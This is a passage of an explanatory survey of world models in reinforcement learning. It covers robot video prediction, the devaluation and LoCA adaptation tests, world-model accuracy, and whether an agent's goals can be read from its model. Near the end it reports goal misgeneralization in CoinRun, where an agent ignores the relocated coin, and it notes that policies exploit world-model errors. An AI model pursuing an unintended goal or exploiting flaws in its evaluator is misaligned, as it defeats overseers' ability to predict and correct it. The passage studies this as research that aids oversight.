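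A policy's dependence on the predicted future also varies during a task. In *Learning to Use Imagination*, Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2026) disturbed different parts of the predicted future on a real robot. The more distant frames mattered more while the robot was searching for an object or approaching it, and the nearest frames mattered more during grasping and placing.

GreenWAM, a world action model from October 2026, provides the best evidence in favour of watching the predicted video. Sidorov and colleagues decoded the model's predictions each time the robot planned a new chunk of actions and compared them with what the camera recorded afterwards. In one episode the robot stacked blocks in the wrong order, and the predicted frames had shown that order. They also reviewed 20 randomly chosen failures in clean scenes, and in 19 of them the prediction correctly showed what happened, including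 the failure. Some predictions showed a block that the robot never released, or an object dropped beside its target.

Predictions were less dependable in randomized scenes, where 13 of 20 failures came from misperceiving the scene. In some of these, the robot grasped the wrong object and its predicted video showed it doing so. Success fell from 85% in the episodes with the most accurate predictions to 27% in those with the least accurate, a group that included a third of all randomized episodes. Episodes with accurate predictions over the first 100 steps succeeded twice as often as those with poor ones, so the difficulty of predicting failing episodes doesn't fully explain the gap.

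These results do not conflict with the experiments on noise. GreenWAM generates its video and actions together from shared information about the scene, so the video can accurately forecast the robot's actions without causing them. Only a test that altered the predicted frames could show whether they caused the wrong stacking order. The forecast may be enough for a person who only wants a warning. In *When to Trust Imagination*, for instance, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare predicted with observed futures to decide when a robot should replan.

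The forecast can also be misleading. Qiao and colleagues found that their model often generated a video of the task succeeding alongside actions that would fail. They used this mismatch to train the action network. The second world model predicted what the actions would lead to, and the network earned more reward the closer that prediction came to the original video and to an image of the goal. Nobody has established why GreenWAM predicted its failures and this model did not, but GreenWAM's training included predicting video from given actions, which may have kept its video and actions consistent.

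In *Beyond Visual Quality*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested whether a program could use predicted futures to choose actions. At each of 48 moments in simulated kitchen tasks, they had a world action model propose 16 pairs of actions and predicted futures, then carried out every proposal to see which ones worked. Choosing at random succeeded in 68.9% of cases, and always choosing a proposal that worked, where there was one, would have succeeded in 79.2%. Choosing by visual similarity scores, a vision-language model's judgements or the world action model's own value estimates closed little of that gap.

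In 42 of the 48 cases, the proposals either all succeeded or all failed, so choosing between them could not change the outcome. The model also provided only one decoded future frame per proposal, which may have hidden differences that a full video would show. In a separate test over complete episodes, the best of 17 scoring methods succeeded 66.8% of the time, compared with 65.9% for a robot that carried out its first proposal.

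## Does the agent change its behaviour when the world or its goals change?

Altering an agent's predictions while it acts requires access to its internals, which psychologists who study animals seldom have, so they devised a test that relies on behaviour alone. They train an animal to perform an action to get an outcome. Then they change the outcome's value, or one fact about the world, and let the animal learn of the change without practising the action. If the action depends on a prediction of its outcome, the animal should act differently at the next opportunity, but if training has only taught the animal to perform the action in that situation, it should carry on as before until new experience corrects it.

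### Outcome devaluation in rats

In 1981 Adams and Dickinson, in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, reported an experiment that became the standard version of this test, *outcome devaluation*. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then made the pellets repellent by pairing them with illness. Finally, they let the rats press the lever again, but gave them no pellets. Withholding the pellets matters because a rat that received one could learn directly that pressing now leads to something unpleasant, and would stop even if it had never previously connected the lever with pellets.

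*Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) explains that to press less for a devalued food, a rat must know that pressing produces the food and judge the food by its current needs. Rats do press less after moderate training, but after extensive training they keep pressing. Psychologists call the first behaviour goal-directed and the second habitual. Drummond and Niv (2024) describe another test of whether behaviour is goal-directed, which leaves the food as attractive as ever but breaks the connection between the action and the food.

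### Choosing between a planner and a habit

*Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) explained these results with two controllers that work in parallel. One is a decision-time planner. It learns that pressing the lever delivers food and that entering the food tray then obtains it, and it computes the value of pressing by searching through those steps. The other stores, or caches, a single number for each action, such as 1 for pressing the lever. That number contains no information about the food, so making the food repellent doesn't change it.

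Each controller also estimates how uncertain its values are, and the animal uses the value from whichever is more certain:

Q(s, a) = mean of Q_tree(s, a), if Var[Q_tree(s, a)] < Var[Q_cache(s, a)]

Q(s, a) = mean of Q_cache(s, a), otherwise

The planner's estimates are more certain early in training because it can apply each new experience to every state at once, while cached values spread slowly from one state to the next. But Daw and colleagues assume that each step of search adds some error, whereas looking up a cached value adds none. With enough training, the cached value of pressing the lever, which is two steps from the food, therefore becomes more certain than the planner's estimate.

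The theory also fits some exceptions to the effect of overtraining. Rats that learn two actions for two different foods stay sensitive to devaluation even after long training. In the model, this happens because their experience is spread over more states, which degrades the cache more than the planner. Entering the food tray also tends to stay sensitive to devaluation because it is only one step from the food, though there is less evidence for this. Lesion studies support separate controllers. Damage to the dorsolateral striatum keeps overtrained rats sensitive to devaluation, while damage to the prelimbic cortex makes even moderately trained rats insensitive.

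Few of the artificial agents described so far have such an arbiter. Dreamer always acts from its policy, and the deep active inference agent with a habit network always plans.

### Habits have been hard to induce in people

Overtraining produces habits much less reliably in humans. When de Wit and colleagues began, one published experiment had found that people who trained for three days were less sensitive to devaluation than people who trained for one. The researchers ran five experiments between 2011 and 2016, including two attempts to repeat that result, and longer training did not produce stronger habits in any of them.

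In one experiment, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists. One group had two practice trials with each warning signal and the other had 33. The researchers then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist, told the students that wrist would get no more shocks, and counted how often they still pressed the pedal for that side. The five experiments had at least 24 people per group, enough for a good chance of detecting an effect about half the size of the original.

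Later researchers had more success. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* reports that longer training with a mobile game made people less sensitive to devaluation. But the most engaged players, who had more training and more rewards, were more likely to stay goal-directed. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* describes a task that reveals inflexible responses within about an hour, but nobody has yet compared its results with those of other habit tasks or with habits in daily life.

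These studies also give reason to doubt that insensitive behaviour implies cached values. In an exploratory analysis of the mobile game, people who relied more on model-free learning were more goal-directed, the opposite of what the two-controller theory suggests. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) notes that some recent accounts attribute habits to repetition itself rather than to model-free learning from reward. De Wit and colleagues point out that a person may fail the test because of a strong habit or because of weak planning. The same ambiguity arises with artificial agents, but researchers can inspect an artificial agent's parts.

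### A locked door

Suppose an agent starts in a hallway with two doors. Food is three steps away through the left door and six steps away through the right. With a reward of 1 for eating and γ = 0.9, the left route is worth 0.9³ ≈ 0.73 and the right route 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53. After long training, the agent's policy assigns probability 0.98 to going left.

Now suppose someone locks the left door, and an engineer corrects the world model to match without letting the agent walk the hallway again. In the corrected model, going left takes two steps to the locked door, two steps back and six more to the food through the right door, so it is worth 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35. Going right from the start takes only the last six steps and is worth 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53. A planner that compares rollouts for both doors therefore turns right at once.

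After its world model is corrected to show that the left door is locked, an agent with an amortized policy still goes left 98% of the time, because the correction did not change the policy's weights. Someone who read the world model might well expect the agent to turn right.

Further training on imagined rollouts would eventually correct the policy, but its strong preference from earlier training slows this down, even when the model is right and the rollouts favour the other door. Suppose the policy converts a score for each door into probabilities with an exponential function, as most policy networks do. The average policy-gradient update to the difference between the scores is then proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of going left. At p = 0.98, the update is about a thirteenth as large as at p = 0.5.

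A search like MuZero's falls between these cases. Under the selection rule and simplifying assumptions of the earlier chess example, a search with a prior of 0.98 for the left door would not try the right door until about the 285th simulation. A search of 50 simulations would therefore still choose left, while one of 800 would choose right.

An amortized policy can pass the test without planning if its training covered the change. If the agent had practised with the left door both locked and unlocked, and its camera now showed the lock, its latent state would be different and the policy could turn right immediately. A fair test therefore needs a change that the policy has not learned to handle.

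### Local Change Adaptation

van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, adapted the animal test for reinforcement learning. Their *Local Change Adaptation* test, or LoCA, uses an environment with two goals, T1 and T2. At first, reaching T1 earns 4 and reaching T2 earns 2, so from most places the best policy is to go to T1. After the agent has learned this, the reward at T1 drops to 1. The agent then trains only in a small zone around T1, which it cannot leave. It can discover that T1 is worth less, but it cannot practise going to T2 instead.

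In this first version, the agent then returned to the whole environment, and the researchers measured how much more training it needed before it went reliably to T2. They multiplied the number of training steps between evaluations by the share of test episodes in which the agent missed T2, and called the sum of these products the LoCA regret. In a small gridworld, a planner that recomputed values throughout its model had a regret of zero, even when it learned the model at a tenth of the usual rate.

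MuZero did not match that. In a version of Mountain Car, where an underpowered cart must build up speed to climb a hill, MuZero's lowest regret was about 2,240 steps, compared with 7,300 for the model-free method Sarsa(λ). Doubling the search from 50 to 100 simulations made little difference.

*Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, 2022) simplified the test. Here, an agent counts as adaptive if it gets close to the best possible return both before the change and while it trains near T1 afterwards. During each evaluation, the agent stops learning and can start anywhere in the environment.

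In one test, PlaNet and DreamerV2 used camera images to control a simulated two-jointed arm that had to reach a target. Neither agent adapted when the reward changed. Emptying the replay buffer at that point and refilling it with 50 episodes of random behaviour did not help.

Wan and colleagues identified four causes of failure:

- *Values updated only where the agent is.* If the agent never recalculates the value of distant states, the news about T1 doesn't reach them. The researchers think this partly explains MuZero's result.
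- *A model that assumes the old policy.* A model that predicts two steps ahead from the current action alone has to assume what the agent will do next. In the earlier gridworld tests, replacing a one-step model with a two-step one raised the regret from 1,680 to 24,870.
- *Old data.* A large replay buffer still contains many records of T1 paying 4, and these distort the updated model.
- *Forgetting.* With a small or emptied buffer, the network learns the new reward at T1 but loses its predictions for places it no longer visits.

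An agent that updates only partially can do worse than one that doesn't update at all. Wan and colleagues compared three simple gridworld agents that each learned a model, and only one adapted. The other two mostly moved back and forth without reaching either goal, while Sarsa(λ) kept going to goal T1 as before and collected the reward of 1.

### A stale policy or a stale model?

PlaNet has no policy network that could go out of date, so its failure suggests that its world model was at fault. For DreamerV2, Wan and colleagues mapped the rewards that the model predicted, which showed the errors directly. The model overestimated the reward at T1 when they kept the old data. After they cleared that data, it predicted the reward at T1 correctly but was wrong everywhere else.

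In the locked-door example, the policy is stale and the model is correct. In both cases the agent makes the old choice, but the remedy differs:

| Out of date | What the model predicts about the left door | If the agent plans with full rollouts now | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy only | locked | turns right | retrain the policy in the model |
| Model only, in an agent that always plans | open | goes left | correct the model |
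| Policy and model | open | goes left | correct the model, then retrain the policy |

An outdated value function complicates this because it can mislead a planner whose model is accurate. If the rollouts stop before reaching the food, the planner relies on stored values for the rest of the route, and those values may date from when the door was unlocked.

LoCA is better at exposing a stale model than a stale policy. The agent keeps training after the reward changes, so a Dreamer agent has time to retrain its policy on imagined rollouts before the researchers evaluate it. The test does not measure the period when the model is already right but the policy is still wrong. DreamerV2's results also don't rule out a stale policy on top of the stale model. Its imagined rollouts start from replayed states, so emptying the buffer also removed the starting states from which the policy could have learned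 to go to T2.

### Repairs

*Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) changes which records the agent discards. An ordinary replay buffer drops its oldest record when it is full, whereas this one drops the oldest record from the same neighbourhood as the new one, using a distance between states that the agent learns at the start of training. New experience near T1 therefore replaces old experience near T1, while records from the rest of the environment remain.

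With this buffer, both PlaNet and DreamerV2 adapted. DreamerV2 correctly predicted a reward of about 1 at T1, but with an ordinary large buffer it predicted about 2.5. In Mountain Car, another agent adapted with about 30,000 records in the new buffer, while adaptation failed with the best ordinary buffer, which held 4.5 million.

Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024), in *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, divided the model itself. Their agent groups states by reward and gives each group its own reward predictor. When an unexpected reward arrives, the agent discards the old records for that group and retrains that group's predictor, leaving the rest of the model frozen. PlaNet and Dreamer adapted faster this way than with local forgetting. They also adapted in harder versions of the test with random variation in the rewards and slippery ground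 around T1.

Dreamer's success after these repairs shows that an agent can pass LoCA without planning when it acts, provided its model stays accurate and its policy has enough time to adjust to the change. Both repairs also keep old states available for training the policy, so they may have fixed an outdated policy as well as an outdated model.

The test tasks were small. In the arm task, for instance, the goal was about 25 actions away on average. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues warn that their buffer may not be enough when goals are farther away, when exploration is hard, or when the change affects how the agent can move rather than its rewards.

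### Newer agents

*Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, a survey from October 2026, still relies on Wan and colleagues' results when it discusses LoCA. It concludes that learning a model and using it for search or training does not show that an agent can revise outdated predictions while keeping valid ones. Most other recent experiments let the agent practise in the changed world, so they measure how quickly it relearns but do not show whether its actions depend on its model.

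*Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (Balloch, 2024) tested DreamerV2 in gridworlds whose rules changed after training. When a different key began to open a door, DreamerV2 adapted sooner than both PPO, a standard model-free method, and an agent that learned explicit rules. When lava became safe to cross, the other two agents found the shortcut this opened, but DreamerV2 never did. This is probably because its old route still worked, so it had no reason to step on the lava. Its model therefore received no evidence of the change, and imagined rollouts could not supply it.

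Relearning can take a lot of experience. The robot agents in *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) needed about 10,000 steps to adapt to one change in how a real scale-model car handled, and about 40,000 to move from a simulated car to the real one. *Reward-Free Continual Adaptation for Resilient Space Robots* (2026) limits what has to be relearned. It updates only the part of a trained DreamerV3 agent's world model that predicts how states change, and freezes the encoder and the reward predictor. This suits a robot whose body or surroundings have changed but whose task has not, because the frozen predictor would still predict rewards for the old task.

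A stale model is easier to detect than a stale policy, because its predictions stop matching the sensor readings. *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference* (2025) tracked the predictions of trained DreamerV3 agents while abruptly changing parts of the simulation. The predictions matched the measurements closely until the change and then diverged. When the change was local, the errors appeared mainly in the affected parts of the robot. A stale policy does not cause such prediction errors. Once the model has learned that the left door is locked, its predictions are accurate again, even if the agent keeps walking up to that door.

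## How accurate are the world models behind successful policies?

In the locked-door example, the world model was correct and the engineer could read it. But a policy can succeed even when the model used to train it has serious errors, and such a model would mislead anyone who read it about the agent's surroundings. In recent experiments, the models of successful agents had large errors, mostly in situations that the agents' own policies did not produce.

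### New policies in frozen models

*Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (Lu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reproduced five agents that learn from imagined rollouts and tested their world models separately from their policies. The researchers froze each agent's finished world model, trained a new policy inside it from scratch using that agent's own learning procedure, and tested the new policy in 20 episodes of the real game. Pong scores range from −21 (losing every point) to 21 (winning every point).

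| Agent | Original policy | New policy from the frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

Random play scores −20.7, so the new policies for DreamerV3 and STORM learned nothing useful. The other three went from winning easily to losing.

The researchers repeated the test on 26 Atari games, leaving out DIAMOND because it takes too much computation. The new policy scored lower than the original in 23 games for DreamerV3, 22 for TWISTER, 22 for Simulus and all 26 for STORM. The gap varied widely. With Simulus, the new policy nearly matched the original in Freeway (30.8 against 31.6) but fell from 8,220 to 0 in Kangaroo. STORM's new policies scored zero in 13 games, including Crazy Climber, where random play earns about 10,800. A policy can do worse than random play if it settles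 on a useless action, which might happen if the model's predictions barely depend on what the agent does. In Pong, STORM's model did respond poorly to actions.

Lu and colleagues trained each agent only once, so any single figure could be unusual. But the new policy did worse in 93 of the 104 comparisons, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

They also took a policy that someone else had trained in real Pong and let it play inside each frozen model, choosing its actions from the model's frames. In DreamerV3's model the ball vanished. In DIAMOND's the player's paddle disappeared, in TWISTER's the ball bounced wrongly off the paddle, and in Simulus's it reversed direction for no reason. When the agents' own policies played inside the same models, the rollouts looked consistent. An engineer who checked a model in the most obvious way, by watching the agent's own imagined games, could therefore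 have missed these faults.

The faulty frames are selected examples from rollouts of 512 steps, much longer than those that train Dreamer's actor, and the researchers did not count how often each fault occurred. The retraining test is stronger evidence because it kept each agent's usual procedure, but that procedure may itself cause part of the drop. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) studied agents that learn from short rollouts starting in a fixed set of recorded states. Some states then occur only at the very end of a rollout, so training uses their value estimates but never corrects them. These agents still failed in most environments when the researchers replaced the learned model with the true dynamics. The Pong study used different learning algorithms and did not include a comparison in which the real game replaced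 the frozen model.

An attempt to repair the models suggests that their errors do matter. Lu and colleagues suspected that the ball, which covers only a few pixels, has too little influence on the training loss, so they added a penalty for errors in those pixels. With the same data and learning procedure, policies trained in the repaired models did better for four of the five designs. DIAMOND's average rose from −9.6 to −1.0 and Simulus's from −16.8 to −5.1, while STORM's stayed at −21. The researchers chose the penalty's strength using the same scores they reported, which probably exaggerates the gains.

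### Accuracy near the current policy

Lu and colleagues' proposed explanation is that a world model only needs to be accurate near the situations the current policy encounters. During training, the model keeps learning from the agent's new real experience. It then supplies variations on that experience, which are enough to improve the policy slightly. Errors elsewhere do little harm as long as the policy avoids those situations. A new policy trained in a frozen model will encounter them because it starts by behaving randomly, and the model cannot learn from the results.

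To test this, they let training run for one and a half times its usual length and froze only the world model, at different points. These are the final Pong scores:

| When the model was frozen | DreamerV3 | DIAMOND | TWISTER | Simulus | STORM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.0 | 20.8 | 21.0 | 14.8 | 20.4 |
| At the usual end of training | −21.0 | 11.4 | 8.8 | 18.9 | 20.0 |
| Three quarters of the way there | −21.0 | 14.5 | 7.4 | 18.2 | 11.6 |
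| Halfway there | −19.0 | 16.2 | 19.2 | 20.5 | −7.2 |

This only partly supports the explanation. Freezing ruined DreamerV3 and weakened DIAMOND and TWISTER, but Simulus did no worse. If the explanation were right, freezing earlier should also have done more damage, but for DIAMOND it did less.

Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence in *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*. They trained DreamerV3 on 31 tasks. An active agent collected its own experience, a passive agent learned from the complete record of that experience, and a tandem agent received the same data in the same order as the active agent but started from different random weights. The passive and tandem agents tended to perform worse than the active agent, and their world models made larger errors along the paths they took when tested. In a simple maze, the places on the active agent's route had been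 visited a median of 650 times in training, compared with 54.5 for the passive agent's route and 37 for the tandem agent's.

Chen and colleagues attribute the active agent's better performance to self-correction. If its model wrongly predicts a high reward somewhere, the agent goes there, finds no reward, and the new data corrects the model. An agent that cannot collect data never discovers the mistake, and its policy learns to exploit it. When such an agent was allowed to collect its own experience, equal to 6% of its dataset, it matched the active agent's performance.

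A model's measured accuracy depends on how the actions are chosen. Hao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Motion Simulator*, trained one DreamerV3 model on the agent's own experience and another on random actions, then had both predict the movements of Cheetah, a simulated running robot, 16 steps ahead. On random movements, the mean squared error was 6.53 for the model trained on the agent's experience and 0.19 for the other. On a skilled agent's movements, the model trained on the agent's experience did better, with an error of 4.89 against 11.13. Over 100 steps, the model trained on random actions was more accurate in both tests. In Reacher, a task with a two-jointed arm, the training data made little difference.

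### Faithful models and latent rollout consistency

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, measured prediction directly instead of training new policies. Let f be the true dynamics, f̂ the learned dynamics, and r(s) the latent state that the encoder produces when the true state is s. They call a latent world model *faithful* if

f̂(r(s), a) = r(f(s, a)) for every state s and action a, and

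r(s) ≠ r(s′) whenever s ≠ s′.

Suppose the robot vacuum cleaner turns left. The first condition requires that predicting the result of the turn in the latent space give the same code as making the turn and encoding the resulting situation. A model that gave every situation the same code would meet this condition perfectly, but the second condition rules out such a model.

*Latent rollout consistency*, or LRC, measures how nearly a model meets the first condition. The model receives a recorded sequence of H actions and predicts the latent state at the end, ẑ_H. The encoder then computes the actual one, z_H, from the recorded observations. Over many episodes,

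LRC(H) = 1 − Σ(z_H − ẑ_H)² / Σ(z_H − z̄_H)²

where z̄_H is the average latent state at that step. A perfect model scores 100%, a model that always predicts the average scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

The researchers tested DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM on three simple tasks: swinging up a pendulum, swinging up a pole on a cart, and reaching a target with Reacher's arm. LeWM learns to predict recorded episodes without reward and has no policy, so a separate planner chooses its actions. Each model learned either from images or from the exact physical state, with four training runs per combination. None of the three models solved the tasks by modelling the dynamics accurately.

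Some results for the pole on a cart show how far reward and prediction can separate:

| Model and input | LRC, 10 steps | LRC, 30 steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3, physical state | 95.2% | 81.9% | 871 |
| TD-MPC2, physical state | 97.4% | 83.4% | 878 |
| TD-MPC2, one image plus true velocities | 79.5% | 5.0% | 865 |
| LeWM, physical state | 100.0% | 99.9% | 757 |
| LeWM, one image plus true velocities | 99.3% | 94.4% | 195 |

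TD-MPC2 got almost as much reward with a model whose predictions were nearly useless 30 steps ahead as with one that predicted much better. LeWM predicted far better than the weaker model from the same input, but got less than a quarter as much reward. LeWM's planner depends entirely on its model, and Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider point out that swinging up the pole takes longer than 30 steps.

The world models captured velocity less accurately than position. The researchers trained small networks called probes to decode physical quantities from the latent states, and compared their errors with those of a control probe trained on shuffled answers. Errors for positions were mostly between 0 and 7% of the control's, while errors for velocities ranged from 3 to 22% and were much larger in models that learned from images. A single image shows the pole's position but not its velocity. Supplying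 the true velocities to an image-based TD-MPC2 raised its 10-step LRC from 29.6% to 80.8%, with little effect on its reward. The same change lowered DreamerV3's LRC from 63.8% to 37.9%, perhaps because the velocities reached its encoder but not the network that forecasts the next state.

These tests used largely random actions to cover a wide range of states. The Cheetah results suggest that DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 could score better on trajectories from their own policies, although the Reacher results offer less support for this. TD-MPC2 also plans only three steps ahead, so a 30-step test requires longer predictions than the agent uses for planning. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider present their findings as counterexamples to the assumption that success implies an accurate model, and do not claim that every latent model fails this way.

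### Why a policy can outperform its model

One possibility they raise is that the policy and value networks contain predictive information of their own, which makes up for errors in the world model. They cite Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), whose *Inverting the Bellman Equation* shows that a value function can imply a model of the world. For a goal g, a consistent value function satisfies

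Q(s, a, g) = E[r(s′, g) + γV(s′, g)]

where s′ is the state that follows action a. Values for a single goal may not determine s′. If the kitchen and the study are both ten steps from the dock, they have the same docking value, so the value of turning left cannot reveal which room is on the left. Values for a second goal, such as reaching the fridge, can separate them. With enough varied goals, only one model of the world fits all the values, and that model is accurate if the values are. In Reacher, Letcher and colleagues recovered accurate dynamics from the values of agents trained on only four goals.

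If this happened in DreamerV3 or TD-MPC2, the engineer would be reading the less accurate of two models. But Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider did not test the idea, and an agent trained for one task has less need than a multi-goal agent to learn values that determine the dynamics.

Dreamer may succeed largely because its policy needs only predictions that are good enough for the next few steps, rather than a long accurate forecast. When Dreamer acts, its encoder corrects the latent state with every new observation, so prediction errors have little chance to build up as they do over 30 simulated steps. In training, its rollouts are short and start from real situations.

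Learning to predict may help an agent even when its predictions are poor. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) describes agents that practised predicting observations in text-based household and science tasks. Some trained with mismatched observations as the "correct" answers. Their predictions were much less accurate, but they kept a substantial part of the improvement in task performance from this training.

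### Wrong models and unreadable models

A world model's errors can mislead an engineer, and an engineer may learn nothing from a model that no one trained to be readable. DreamerV3's model learns to reconstruct images, so anyone can watch its predictions. In Pong, those predictions were easy to read but sometimes wrong, showing a court with no ball. Comparing predictions with real play exposes such errors, and training the model on more real experience can reduce them.

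TD-MPC2 and LeWM do not learn to reconstruct their observations, and MuZero's model only has to predict what matters for rewards, values and moves. A latent state in such a model could serve the agent well and still mean nothing to a person, and more accurate predictions would not make it easier to interpret. An engineer needs a probe or a decoder to read it, and if that fails, the information may be missing or just hard to extract. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider showed that extraction can be difficult even when nothing is missing. They scrambled the physical state of the cart and pole with layers that lose no information before passing it to LeWM. The agent solved the task with one such layer but failed with two or three.

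A successful probe doesn't show that a world model predicts accurately either. In another experiment, the researchers gave a planner the exact state and a perfect simulator, then added noise to the simulator's predictions. A probe still read the current state without error, but LRC and reward both fell. A probe can therefore correctly decode a robot's position even when the model wrongly predicts where the robot will be after a left turn.

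### Evidence that models can be accurate

Some evidence suggests that the models of successful agents are not generally poor guides to the world. Some models predict accurately along the paths that policies actually take, and new agents can use some frozen models successfully.

*World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference* tests how accurate the world model is along the agent's own path. At each step, DreamerV3's model predicts the next 16 steps, with the agent's own actor choosing the actions, and the program later compares the prediction with what happened. The two matched closely until the researchers changed the robot or its surroundings. *Dreamer-SAC* (2026) reports a similar check on a driving agent, replaying the real actions from 512 recorded trajectories. The model's predictions were consistent with reality over short horizons but drifted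 over longer ones. The model also overestimated the probability of large penalties, such as those for collisions, so a person reading its predictions would expect more crashes than occurred.

For text-based agents, a world model's accuracy depends on whether the agent has already seen the information needed for the prediction. In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on a policy's experience of household tasks. It predicted 99.7% of new observations exactly when they followed from what the agent had already seen, but only 26% of those that revealed unseen objects, such as the contents of a closed cabinet. The predictions were still useful for choosing among the policy's suggestions. The agent succeeded in 66.4% of games when the researchers chose by predicted results, and in 70.4% when they chose by real results.

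Dreamer 4 provides the best evidence that a newcomer can use a frozen model. Hafner and colleagues had a person play Minecraft inside the model, a role similar to that of the outside controller in the Pong study. The player completed 14 of 16 tasks, including building a wall and riding a boat, compared with five in the best earlier model. The model retains only 9.6 seconds of context, and inventory items sometimes changed by themselves. Dreamer 4's policy also improved inside the frozen model, but its training kept it close to human play, where the model had plenty of data.

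Hao and colleagues trained a model on random movements, froze it, and then trained new policies inside it. On three simple control tasks, these policies scored nearly as well as policies trained in the real environment. On Cheetah, the policy stopped improving at a low score as it reached states that the model's data didn't cover. In robotics, *PlayWorld* (2026) compared predicted and real success rates for 18 policies and found a correlation of 0.88, although the model had learned from the behaviour of only one policy, which was not among the 18.

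An inaccurate model can also be good enough for comparing policies. If it underestimates every policy's return by the same amount, it still ranks them correctly. Ariq and Ahmad (2026), in *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, tested this with 45 policies on each of two simulated robot tasks. The model's rankings agreed well with the real ones (rank correlations of 0.96 and 0.80). But when they trained ten policies per task further against the frozen model, the policies' real returns fell by an average of 22 and 29 points, on tasks where the best policies earned about 116 and 171.

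*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect such failures. It calls a model exploitable if the model ranks one policy above another that is actually better. The paper proves that, apart from trivial cases, any model that does not rank all policies correctly is exploitable even within a small continuous range of policies. The proof does not establish how common or serious these mistakes are. But training inside a model searches for policies that the model rates highly, so it is more likely to find the mistakes than only evaluating a policy that was trained elsewhere.

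## Can an agent's intentions be read from its world model?

Even an error-free world model would not show what its agent is trying to achieve. It predicts what would follow from each action, but not which of those results the agent is acting to bring about. If two results always occur together in training, nothing in the model shows which one the policy pursues. An accurate model is still useful, because an engineer can use it to simulate the policy in situations where one result can occur without the other.

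### What it takes to intend an outcome

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, define an agent as intending to cause an outcome with its action if another action would be just as good for the agent once it was guaranteed to produce the same outcome. In one of their examples, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance money, knowing the fire will also destroy Alice's car.

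Suppose the payment is worth 10 to Bob, losing the garage costs him 3, and he doesn't care about the car. Setting the fire is worth 7 to him, and leaving the garage alone is worth 0. If the insurer were certain to pay anyway, leaving the garage alone would be worth 10 and Bob would have no reason to burn it, so he intended to get the payment. If something else were certain to destroy the car, leaving the garage alone would still be worth 0 and Bob would still start the fire, so the loss of the car was a side effect he foresaw but did not intend.

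In symbols, an agent following policy π intends a set of outcomes Y if there is an alternative policy π̂ for which

E_π[U] ≤ E_π̂[U, with Y fixed as it would be under π]

where U is the agent's utility, a number for how good things are by its own lights, and no smaller set would do. An agent may need several reasons to act. For example, Alice might give to charity only because the gift helps people, impresses her friends and lowers her taxes. She intends all three, but not the newsletter that comes with them, because the inequality holds without it.

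An agent intends the means to its goal as well as the goal itself. A robot that fetches coffee also intends to get the beans and to stay switched on, since it could skip either step if someone guaranteed that step's result. The test also uses the agent's beliefs rather than the facts. In an old philosophical example, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him and accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis does not intend that death, because he does not know who the pedestrian is.

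The definition therefore requires beliefs about what each action would cause, preferences among the results, and a choice that depends on both. A world model supplies only the beliefs. If Bob had a readable world model, both the payment and the burnt car would appear in it as near-certain results of the fire. Many world models also predict reward, but the designers chose that reward signal, and the policy may have learned to pursue something else.

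### Two agents in one corridor

In a hypothetical corridor of eleven squares, numbered 0 to 10 from left to right, an agent starts on square 5 and earns a reward of 1 for reaching a coin on square 10. Two such agents share a world model that is accurate wherever the coin is placed. One agent's policy moves towards the coin, while the other's always moves right.

In training, both agents take five steps to the right and collect the coin every time. Watching them for longer does not help, because both policies make the observed behaviour equally probable:

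P(seeks coin | data) / P(goes right | data) = prior odds × P(data | seeks coin) / P(data | goes right) = prior odds × 1

An observer who starts at even odds will still be at even odds after a million episodes. Moving the coin to square 2 separates the agents at once:

| | Coin on square 10 | Coin on square 2 |
|---|---|---|
| What the shared model predicts | five steps right reach the coin | three steps left reach the coin |
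| Agent that seeks the coin | goes right | goes left |
| Agent that always goes right | goes right | goes right |

The world model is correct in both columns. An engineer who read it and assumed that an agent rewarded for collecting coins must want coins would wrongly expect the second agent to turn left.

### Goal misgeneralization in CoinRun

Langosco, Koch and colleagues produced this situation in a real agent in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). CoinRun is a simple platform game with a new level each time. The agent starts at the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level. They call this *goal misgeneralization*,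 meaning that the agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

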